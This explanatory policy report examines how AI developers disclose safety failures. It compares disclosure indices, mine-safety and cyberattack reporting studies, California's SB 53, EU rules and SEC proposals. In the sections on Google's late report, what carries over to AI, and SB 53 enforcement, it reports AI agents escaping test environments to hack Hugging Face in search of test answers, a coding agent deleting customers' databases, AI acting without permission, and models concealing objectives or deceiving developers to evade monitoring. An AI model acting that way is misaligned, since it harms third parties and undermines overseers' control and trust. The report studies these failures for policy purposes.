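Most of the transparency index has little to do with failures. A company earns points for disclosing its water use or the languages in its training data, and full marks on all 34 indicators about resources contributed a lot to IBM's record score. A few indicators come closer to measuring candor, because they reward a company for reporting incidents or publishing results that might embarrass it.

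| What the company disclosed | Listed | Private | Listed without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of risk tests, when the model was released | 1 of 5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 1 of 5 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Which outside parties it hired to test risks | 2 of 5 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Monitoring after release (average share of seven indicators) | 46% | 41% | 32% |

IBM was the only listed company to publish the results of its risk tests at release. Among private developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and AI21 Labs did so. Of the seven monitoring indicators, one covers security incidents and one covers misuse. The other five concern matters such as rewards for people who find flaws, so a company could earn most of the points without describing a failure. OpenAI earned five of the seven points, Anthropic four, Google three, Meta two and xAI none.

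The safety index has one indicator on reporting serious incidents to governments and another on how companies respond to harm, but neither has its own published grade because the experts graded whole domains. In information sharing, the domain that includes incident reporting, the listed companies averaged 1.50 and the private ones 1.68. For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded "No information found" for a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It did note Google's promise to "aim to share" information with authorities if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety.

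A company could even score lower on the harm indicator for being candid, because the indicator, like the four tests, covers only incidents that have become public. The experts can partly correct for this by crediting a good response, as they did when they judged that Alibaba had "properly addressed" an incident in which its AI acted without permission.

### Google's late safety report

These scores barely reflect when a developer discloses information, though timing matters a great deal for candor. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its counterpart to Anthropic's system cards. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google said the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model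 became generally available, although anyone could already use it.

The card appeared three weeks after the release, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. That may be true, but the lawmakers mainly complained that Google had not published the safety information when it released the model.

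Google's stock market listing did not stop it from publishing a model card late, because no SEC deadline applies to these cards. Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Among private companies, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without its own card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published the card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model that July, while Anthropic published its report on Claude 4 on the day of release.

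A company that publishes its risk tests late, as Google did, loses about one point on the transparency index for not disclosing them at release, the same as a company that never publishes them. The safety index doesn't measure such delays either, so Google DeepMind's C in 2026 doesn't show whether it now publishes them more promptly. The experts did find its model cards that year slightly less detailed than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

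### Other explanations for the scores

Cooperation with the scorers explains much more of the difference in scores than ownership does. Companies that wrote their own reports for the transparency index averaged 54 points, against 25 for the rest. Four of the five listed companies wrote their own, but only three of the eight private ones did. Among those seven, the private companies averaged 57.7 points and the listed companies 51.5. Companies gained an average of 9.7 points by responding to their draft scores, slightly more than the listed companies' overall lead over private ones. The pattern is similar in the safety index, where the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places.

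Listing might make a company more likely to cooperate, because a company that files quarterly reports already has staff who collect information from many departments and clear it for publication. However, Microsoft has such staff and still declined to cooperate.

Scores also differ by business model. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Among the four companies that sell mainly to businesses, the two listed ones averaged 67 and the two private ones 69. Among the seven that serve both, the listed companies averaged 4.5 points more than the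 private ones. Business model therefore accounts for much of the gap between listed and private companies, but perhaps not all of it.

Developers that release their models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run the model, averaged 50 points, against 35 for the others. Three of the five listed companies release weights. Among developers that do, listed and private companies were less than two points apart on average. Releasing weights doesn't guarantee a high score, though, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all did so and scored 32 or less.

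The evidence is mixed on whether companies with many products give less attention to documenting each model. In the safety index, Anthropic and OpenAI, which do little besides AI, ranked ahead of Google and Meta. But DeepSeek and Mistral are just as specialized and came last, while IBM, whose business ranges from mainframes to consulting, has the highest transparency score on record.

Safety branding is a better explanation for Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the careful developer and would look worse than its rivals if it published little. It led five of the safety index's six domains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rated companies' plans for managing severe risks, placed Anthropic first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and both companies are private. However, a safety brand doesn't bind a company to its promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat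 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

Company culture is the hardest of these to measure, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue it. The best evidence that management's choices matter comes from IBM and Meta, which were both listed throughout. In 2024, IBM scored 64 on the transparency index and Meta scored 60. A year later, under new, stricter criteria for both, IBM scored 95 and Meta scored 31.

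## Mine-safety records in annual reports: a test of disclosure by listed companies

There are too few AI developers to test statistically whether a stock-market listing changes how they behave. But the United States has thousands of mines, and since 2010 some of their owners have had to include safety records in SEC filings while others have not. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) used this difference in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* to test whether a filing duty makes companies safer. The records were already public, so the study is more about how companies behave than about how open they are.

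### What the law added to SEC filings

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal inspectorate, had published each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, but Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, complained that there was "no requirement to publicly disclose safety records". He responded to the explosion by adding Section 1503 to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks and financial markets.

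Section 1503 applies to companies that file with the SEC and operate a mine, directly or through a subsidiary. According to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), their periodic reports must cover specified safety violations, the related fines and legal actions, and deaths. The companies must also file an 8-K when they receive certain orders from MSHA. The main one is an imminent danger order, which requires miners to leave the affected area until the danger has passed. The company has four business days to report it.

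The duty has no materiality threshold. Christensen and colleagues reproduce the 10-K for 2014 in which the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway listed 65 serious citations, one imminent danger order and $265,000 in proposed fines at its coal mines and clay pits. It also named 20 sites with nothing to report. Berkshire earned nearly $20 billion that year, so under the ordinary rules it could have left all of this out. Microsoft's admission of unnamed "instances" in which its AI went wrong gives much less detail.

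Repeating public records in a filing could still inform people, because MSHA's website was obscure and hard to use. In 2015 it ranked about 54,500th among US websites, and it listed mines under their immediate operators. To connect the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming with Berkshire, an investor had to know that Berkshire owned an energy group that owned PacifiCorp, which owned most of the Bridger Coal Company.

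### Comparing mines before and after

The researchers used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare 2,726 mines whose owners file with the SEC and 23,533 whose owners do not. Most of the filers were listed companies, but a private company with registered bonds also has to file.

The researchers compared how much the filers' mines and the other mines each changed after 2010, a method economists call difference-in-differences. They included the other mines because mining was already becoming safer and a disaster can make every owner more careful. They measured each group against its own earlier record because the filers' mines were larger and more often produced coal.

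Suppose inspectors wrote these numbers of citations per 100 hours of inspection:

| Owner | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with the SEC | 8.0 | 6.4 | −20% |
| Does not file | 10.0 | 9.0 | −10% |

The mines outside the law improved by 10%. If the filers' mines would have done the same without it, they would have ended at 8.0 × 0.90 = 7.2 citations. They ended at 6.4 instead:

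6.4 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 0.89,

or 11% fewer citations than expected. The "before" figures are close to the real averages and 11% is the study's main estimate, but the changes in the table are hypothetical.

Injuries fell by 13% in the same kind of comparison. The researchers counted only injuries that killed someone, permanently disabled them, or kept them off work for at least a week, because mines can more easily leave minor injuries unreported. The study appeared in a journal the following year as *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017).

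The improvement had a cost. Coal mines subject to the law produced about 7% less per hour of work, relative to other coal mines. The researchers assumed a wage of $25 an hour, output of four tons an hour and a price of $50 a ton, so that wages were 12.5% of revenue. The extra labor cost was then about

0.071 × 12.5% ≈ 0.9% of revenue.

They did not try to judge whether the added safety was worth it.

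### Why the filings may have mattered

Inspectors may have become more lenient once serious citations had to appear in SEC filings. That could explain some of the fall in citations, but not the fall in injuries. An inspector who wanted to spare a company would probably have downgraded serious violations to minor ones, which companies do not have to report. Minor citations would then have risen, but they fell by about 6%. Serious citations fell more, by about 21%, so some leniency is possible.

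The effect of the disaster itself is harder to rule out. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% and productivity fell by 11%, the same pattern of safer but slower work. But the disaster would explain the 2010 result only if SEC filers reacted to it more strongly than other owners did.

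As a check, Christensen and colleagues looked at 2006, when two accidents in West Virginia killed 14 workers and Congress tightened safety law for every mine. The two groups of mines responded alike, and their records followed similar trends before 2010. Matching mines by size and type hardly changed the estimate for injuries but reduced the one for citations by about a quarter. The filing duty is therefore the most likely explanation, though the companies subject to it were not a random sample.

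Investors seem to have been part of the reason. Before the law, share prices did not react measurably when MSHA posted an imminent danger order on its website. Afterward, when the company also had to file an 8-K, its shares fell an average of 0.7% over five trading days. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more when an order appeared in an 8-K than when it appeared only on the website.

These effects are small, and some are barely statistically significant. Only 37 of the 151 companies in the study filed any such 8-K. Managers may also have improved safety because they were ashamed of the violations or because they had to certify reports that now included them, but the researchers could not measure how much either mattered.

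### Whether listing itself makes companies less careful

Listed companies may not run safer mines than private ones, despite the fall in injuries. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) studied 4,257 US coal mines to see what happened when a mine's owner went public or sold it to a listed company. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%, while those they thought most likely to cause one did not rise. Deaths increased by about 0.1 per mine per year, more than four times the sample average of 0.022. Output per hour rose by 13%.

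Violations rose mainly at mines with the largest productivity gains, and only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that an owner who runs a private company knows why profits fell, but shareholders of a listed company can't easily tell bad luck from bad management, so in a bad year its managers take risks that will probably go unnoticed.

Their evidence is limited because a mine that changes hands usually gets new managers as well as new shareholders, and only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed. Deaths are also rare enough for a few accidents to affect the result, although the increase remained when the researchers counted only accidents that killed one miner. The two mining studies are compatible because listing may make a mine riskier while a specific reporting duty offsets part of the added risk.

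Caskey and Ozel (2017) found evidence of similar pressure in other industries, using federal records of injuries at individual workplaces. Injury rates were roughly 10% to 15% higher at companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies that met or just beat forecasts had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending, which suggests that some reached the forecast in ways that made work more dangerous. The difference in injury rates was smaller where unions were stronger. The study doesn't include private companies, but analysts rarely publish profit forecasts for them.

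This gives some support to Altman's view that a period of safety concerns is a bad time to list. An AI developer falling short of its quarterly forecast could release a model before it finished testing, much as a mine manager might postpone repairs. However, private companies can face similar pressure from competitors and from investors in their next funding round.

Some private companies also had better pollution records than listed ones. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, matched US environmental records for 2007 to 2016 with company accounts. After adjusting for industry, state, size and other differences, they found that independent private companies emitted 33% less greenhouse gas than listed ones, and 72% less among the largest emitters. Private companies owned by private equity firms did not differ clearly from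 listed companies.

The result depends on those adjustments, since the independent companies emitted more per dollar of revenue before the adjustments. Many private energy companies are also cooperatives owned by their customers, which makes them a poor model for OpenAI, whose large outside investors expect a return.

Shive and Forster also compared private companies that filed 10-Ks with private companies that did not. The filers emitted more than twice as much, probably in part because they included the largest energy producers. Companies did not have to state their emissions in a 10-K, so this comparison shows only that filing in general was not associated with cleaner production. Companies that mentioned "greenhouse gas" more often in their 10-Ks emitted more, so their warnings were somewhat informative, but there was no sign that writing them reduced emissions.

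### Listed companies that hid serious cyberattacks

Mine owners had little chance to hide violations, because inspectors had already published them. Cyberattacks are more like AI failures, because often only the company knows about them. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied 276 attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015, and summarize their research in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider revealed it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it.

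| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Average severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Share price in the days around the news | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price over the following month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

In the remaining 86 cases, the company treated the attack as immaterial.

The researchers used share prices to estimate when managers choose to disclose attacks. When a company reports no attack, investors mark its shares down for the chance that it is hiding one. That discount equals the probability of a hidden attack multiplied by the average loss a hidden attack causes. A manager who wants to protect the share price will disclose an attack only if the loss from disclosing is smaller than this discount.

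Disclosed attacks cost 0.72% on average over a month. If those losses are spread evenly between zero and the manager's cutoff, the cutoff is twice the average, or 1.44%. The probability at which managers start to disclose is then

1.44% ÷ 3.56% ≈ 40%.

Managers tended to disclose an attack only when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened. The true figure could be higher, because part of the 3.56% may be a penalty for the concealment itself. The data also exclude undiscovered attacks.

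For most of this period, SEC guidance called on companies to disclose material attacks, but companies decided for themselves what was material. A clearer duty may work better. In a later study of insider trading, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on an undisclosed attack where state law clearly required them to report it than where they could decide whether to disclose it.

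### Which conditions carry over to AI

*Identification and generalizability in accounting research* (Glaeser and Guay, 2017), a published discussion of the mining study, considers how far the study's results apply elsewhere. The biggest obstacle to applying them to AI is that nobody outside the companies keeps a standard count of failures. MSHA must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and its inspectors all apply the same legal definition of a serious violation. The mine's owner only copies the results into its filing. METR and the UK AI Security Institute examine some AI models, but neither issues citations.

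The lack of an inspector would also make prompt reporting hard to enforce. When a coding agent deletes customers' databases, as in the August example, no official issues an order that triggers a four-day reporting deadline. The developer would have to decide whether the deletion counted as a reportable failure, just as companies now decide whether a cyberattack is material enough for an 8-K.

A duty to publish such a count could discourage companies from looking for failures. Anthropic found the first three cases in which Claude had entered real computer systems by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A developer that searched none could report zero, and investors comparing the two would think the careless company was safer. Managers could then improve their record by searching less. Mine owners cannot reduce their citations this way, because they do not control the inspections.

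Outsiders would also find it hard to know whether the duty had worked. The fall in mining citations is convincing largely because serious injuries, which are difficult to hide, fell too. If reported AI failures dropped by 11% after a new rule, they could not tell whether the systems had improved or the companies had become more secretive.

Investor pressure would probably vary among developers. Investors generally reacted more strongly to mining 8-Ks from companies whose main business was mining, so a report of a serious AI failure should matter more to Anthropic's shareholders than to Alphabet's. The average mining 8-K lowered the share price by only 0.41% over two days, too little to notice at Alphabet.

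Managers also need to know how to fix the problem. Mine operators have detailed safety rules to follow, and some AI failures have similarly clear fixes. For example, Anthropic could have checked whether the biological filters were on for its contractors. But no one yet has a reliable way to stop a model from concealing its objectives, and requiring companies to file disclosures would not provide one.

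The lack of a materiality threshold would be easier to copy. Congress could require developers to report specified AI failures however little they cost, as it did for mine violations. The rule would matter most for failures that are still secret, since filings would add little to what newspapers have already reported about Bing or Grok. But companies would also find secret failures the easiest to leave out.

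Even a well-designed rule would miss some developers if it applied only to companies that file with the SEC. Section 1503 did not cover about 90% of the mines in the study, although these mines were smaller on average. Their owners also avoided the productivity loss that the filers appear to have accepted. On 5 December 2026, a similar rule for AI would have covered Anthropic but not OpenAI.

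## California's SB 53 and other duties that ignore who owns the company

A reporting duty based on the AI model rather than on SEC filings would also cover OpenAI. California, New York and the European Union regulate developers mainly by how much computing power they used to train their models, so OpenAI has the same duties under these laws as Alphabet.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Several of its duties, and all of its civil penalties, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.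 All six developers easily exceed the revenue threshold. Microsoft is the only one that might not meet the computing threshold, because much of the AI it sells comes from OpenAI.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release each new frontier model. A developer that publishes this summary late, as Google did with its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now face a penalty, whether or not it is publicly listed.

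Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute recognizes four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

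Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in the value of shares, which is the harm that shareholder suits compensate, does not count as damage.

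The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. This ban is broader than the antifraud rule because it applies whether or not anyone is buying or selling shares. It is also more lenient, since it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The ban covers statements like Anthropic's February 2026 claim that it manually vetted people who used Claude without biological filters. Anthropic could answer that it had overlooked its contractors, which would show good faith but might not show that the claim was reasonable. California is not known to have taken action over the claim.

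Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about what Alphabet earned every four minutes in 2025.

SB 53 protects some employees whom the securities whistleblower rules leave out. An engineer who handles the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager without having to show that anyone misled an investor. The new protection does not cover colleagues in other jobs or disclosures to a newspaper.

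CalMatters (2025) noted that SB 53's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". The public can read the frameworks and model reports, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security, but not the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law.

### One failure under both systems

The coding agent that deleted several hundred customers' databases on 15 August would probably not trigger SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the damage would have to exceed $1 billion.

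But suppose one of the customers was a hospital, and a patient received the wrong drug dose because the records had disappeared. A loss of control that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident. The statute does not define "loss of control", so the developer might argue that an agent that merely misunderstood an instruction was never out of control. If the developer accepts that the incident qualifies, and learned of the injury on the same day, the following deadlines apply.

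| Date | Under SB 53 | Under SEC rules, if the developer is listed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August | An appropriate authority hears of it, if lives are still at risk | Nothing due |
| 30 August | The Office of Emergency Services receives a short description | Nothing due |
| 9 November | Nothing further due | Investors and the public may read of it in a 10-Q, if it is material |
| The following year | The legislature and governor receive anonymized totals | The 10-K may include a sentence or two |

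California would learn of the failure whether or not it was material, and ten weeks before investors did. But the state's form covers only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not cover how many people the failure affected or why the safeguard failed. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

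If the developer is private, the SEC column is empty. Neither system would give the patient's family a prompt and specific public account.

The two systems could still reinforce each other. A report to the state would show that the company knew of the failure by 30 August. If the company stated in its November 10-Q that nothing material had changed, shareholders could use the report as evidence in a suit like the one over Google+. They would probably have to survive a motion to dismiss before they could demand a copy, so they would first have to learn of the failure from another source.

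### The first year of enforcement

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a state complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

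Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the hacks were close to what the lawmakers behind SB 53 had feared, but the state said they did not meet the reporting threshold. No one is known to have been hurt, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. Only the provision on deception might have applied, and it requires proof that the model deceived its own developer and that catastrophic risk rose materially.

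OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This change would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but not the August deletion or a chatbot that encourages a suicide.

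OpenAI may have disclosed much less than it knew. After serving a subpoena on the company on 30 September, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued it on 16 November. His complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The public had therefore heard of at most

27 ÷ 80 ≈ 34%

of them. If the count is right, OpenAI's reports on its escaped models fail the test of completeness, however detailed they were about the incidents they covered. OpenAI might reply that many of the others were trivial. Its spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. No comparable figure exists for Google or Meta, so the complaint does not show that a listed company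 would have disclosed more.

Bonta relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, for every violation. If each of the 53 or more unpublished incidents counted as one violation by both, the penalty would be at least

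53 × 2 × $2,500 = $265,000.

A court could instead count the people misled, which would produce a far larger sum. The state is also seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to stop them.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. A developer violates the law if it does not follow its own framework, so the accusation is serious if true. OpenAI disputed a similar complaint that the group made in February about an earlier model.

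As of 5 December 2026, California was not known to have collected any penalty under SB 53. No incident reports were public either, though the secrecy rule means the state could have received several. The state's first annual summary is due in 2027. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including on expanded incident reporting. The recommendations had not appeared by 17 November, when Moses (2026) published *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

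Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted part of this. The group, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The OpenAI case fits that prediction, since Bonta began investigating only after the attack was public. It also suggests that an investigator with a subpoena can learn far more than readers of voluntary reports.

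### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the law close to California's, as IAPP's *The new frontier* explains. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but did not adopt California's whistleblower protections.

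The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than SB 53. Its duty to report serious incidents applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. A serious incident includes one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property, even if the developer never lost control of the model. If a chatbot contributed to a user's suicide in Europe, its developer might have to report it, although neither SB 53 nor SEC rules would normally require this.

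The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

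| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Revenue test | $500 million for the fullest duties | $500 million | None |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
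| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What the public learns of incidents | Anonymized annual totals | Annual report by the office | No routine publication |

On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, the highest European fine would be about

0.03 × $13 billion = $390 million,

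slightly more than Alphabet paid to settle the Google+ suit. The Hugging Face attack, which fell outside California's law, was reportable under the European one, according to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, who warns that future incidents may not be.

Illinois passed a law similar to SB 53 in mid-2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warns that the federal government may try to override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

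### The SEC's plans for lighter reporting

While states have been adding duties, the SEC has been trying to reduce its own disclosure requirements. Its chair, Atkins, opened a review of all of Regulation S-K in January and asked for comments by April. The SEC's half-yearly reporting plan was still pending in late November 2026.

The SEC has also weakened a way for shareholders to request information. Investors in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have used shareholder proposals, which go to a vote at the annual meeting, to ask for reports on AI risks. Companies that wanted to leave out a proposal used to ask SEC staff whether they would object. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests for the coming annual-meeting season, which left companies to decide more cases themselves.

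The main proposal in the other direction, the Investor Advisory Committee's recommendation on AI disclosure, is only advice. Atkins responded that existing rules require companies to report material effects of new technology. The SEC is not known to have proposed a rule based on the recommendation by 5 December 2026.

### Whether securities law is the right tool

Several former SEC commissioners have argued that very large private companies should not be able to avoid public reporting. In 2021 Allison Herren Lee, then a commissioner, suggested that the SEC reconsider how it counts holders of record, so that a fund with 300 investors might no longer count as one holder. In 2023 Caroline Crenshaw, also a commissioner at the time, proposed requiring more disclosure from companies that raise large sums in private placements. The SEC adopted neither idea.

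Senator Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced a bill in 2022 that would have based the duty on size. It would have applied to companies worth at least $700 million, not counting shares held by insiders and other affiliates, or to those with $5 billion in revenue and 5,000 employees. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in August 2026. Even if affiliates held three-quarters of it, the rest would be worth

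0.25 × $852 billion = $213 billion,

about 300 times Reed's threshold. The bill did not become law, and Congress has shown more interest in making private investment easier. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the INVEST Act, which would let more people buy shares in private placements.

Supporters of these proposals can point to the confusion over OpenAI's losses. An audited 10-K would have cleared it up and made OpenAI's executives personally responsible for what the report said.

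Opponents reply that reporting is expensive and already discourages companies from listing. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu tested this in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), using the many disclosure rules that apply only to companies above a certain size. They found unusually many companies just below those thresholds, which suggests that some stayed small to avoid the rules. They estimated from this pattern that compliance costs the median listed company 4.1% of its market value, but they also found that rising costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

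The cost objection is weak for the largest AI developers. Much of the expense of reporting is fixed, so it is a far smaller share of the value of a company like OpenAI than of a typical listed company, and SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026 despite the expense. A duty based on size would also remove one reason to stay private, since staying private would no longer exempt a company from reporting.

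Materiality is a more serious difficulty. If OpenAI had to file a 10-K, it could do as Microsoft does and acknowledge "instances" of AI failure without naming any. Congress could add a specific duty without a materiality test, as it did for mines, but many securities lawyers think the SEC is the wrong agency to enforce such rules. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC under President Obama, complained in 2013 that Congress was using securities disclosure to put social pressure on companies rather than to inform investors. One of her examples was a rule about minerals from war zones in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A federal appeals court later struck down part of that rule because forcing companies to describe their own products as not "conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. A requirement to report only the number of incidents would be easier to defend, since it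 would not make a company condemn itself.

The law professor Ann Lipton accepts much of White's diagnosis but draws a different conclusion. In *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), she argues that employees, customers, journalists and regulators have long relied on securities filings, even though lawmakers justify the filings almost entirely by investors' needs. As more companies stay private, these readers lose information that the law never officially promised them. People who want facts about a company's effects on society must also pretend that investors need those facts. Lipton proposes separate public disclosures for people other than investors, required of large companies however they raise money.

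Under that approach, a failure that injured strangers could be reportable even if the company lost no money. The hard part is deciding what to include. Investors share an interest in the value of their shares, but a customer, a neighbor and a competitor may each want different facts, and a company could disclose so much trivia that none of them could find what they need. Limiting the duty to a short list of specified AI failures would avoid most of this problem.

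People who think safety agencies should oversee AI safety can argue that SB 53 is already such a regime. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's approach of trusting companies to manage their risks while giving the government ways to check. They call it a first step and say California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The SEC would have no advantage in judging that information, since its staff do not test models.

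Defenders of securities disclosure can answer that the safety agencies keep most of what they learn secret and that California's fines are tiny. SEC filings become public within minutes, and shareholders can sue over them without waiting for a state official. But California could publish more without changing securities law. Its legislature kept incident reports secret because releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is much weaker once a developer has fixed the fault, and the state could then release the report and name the developer.
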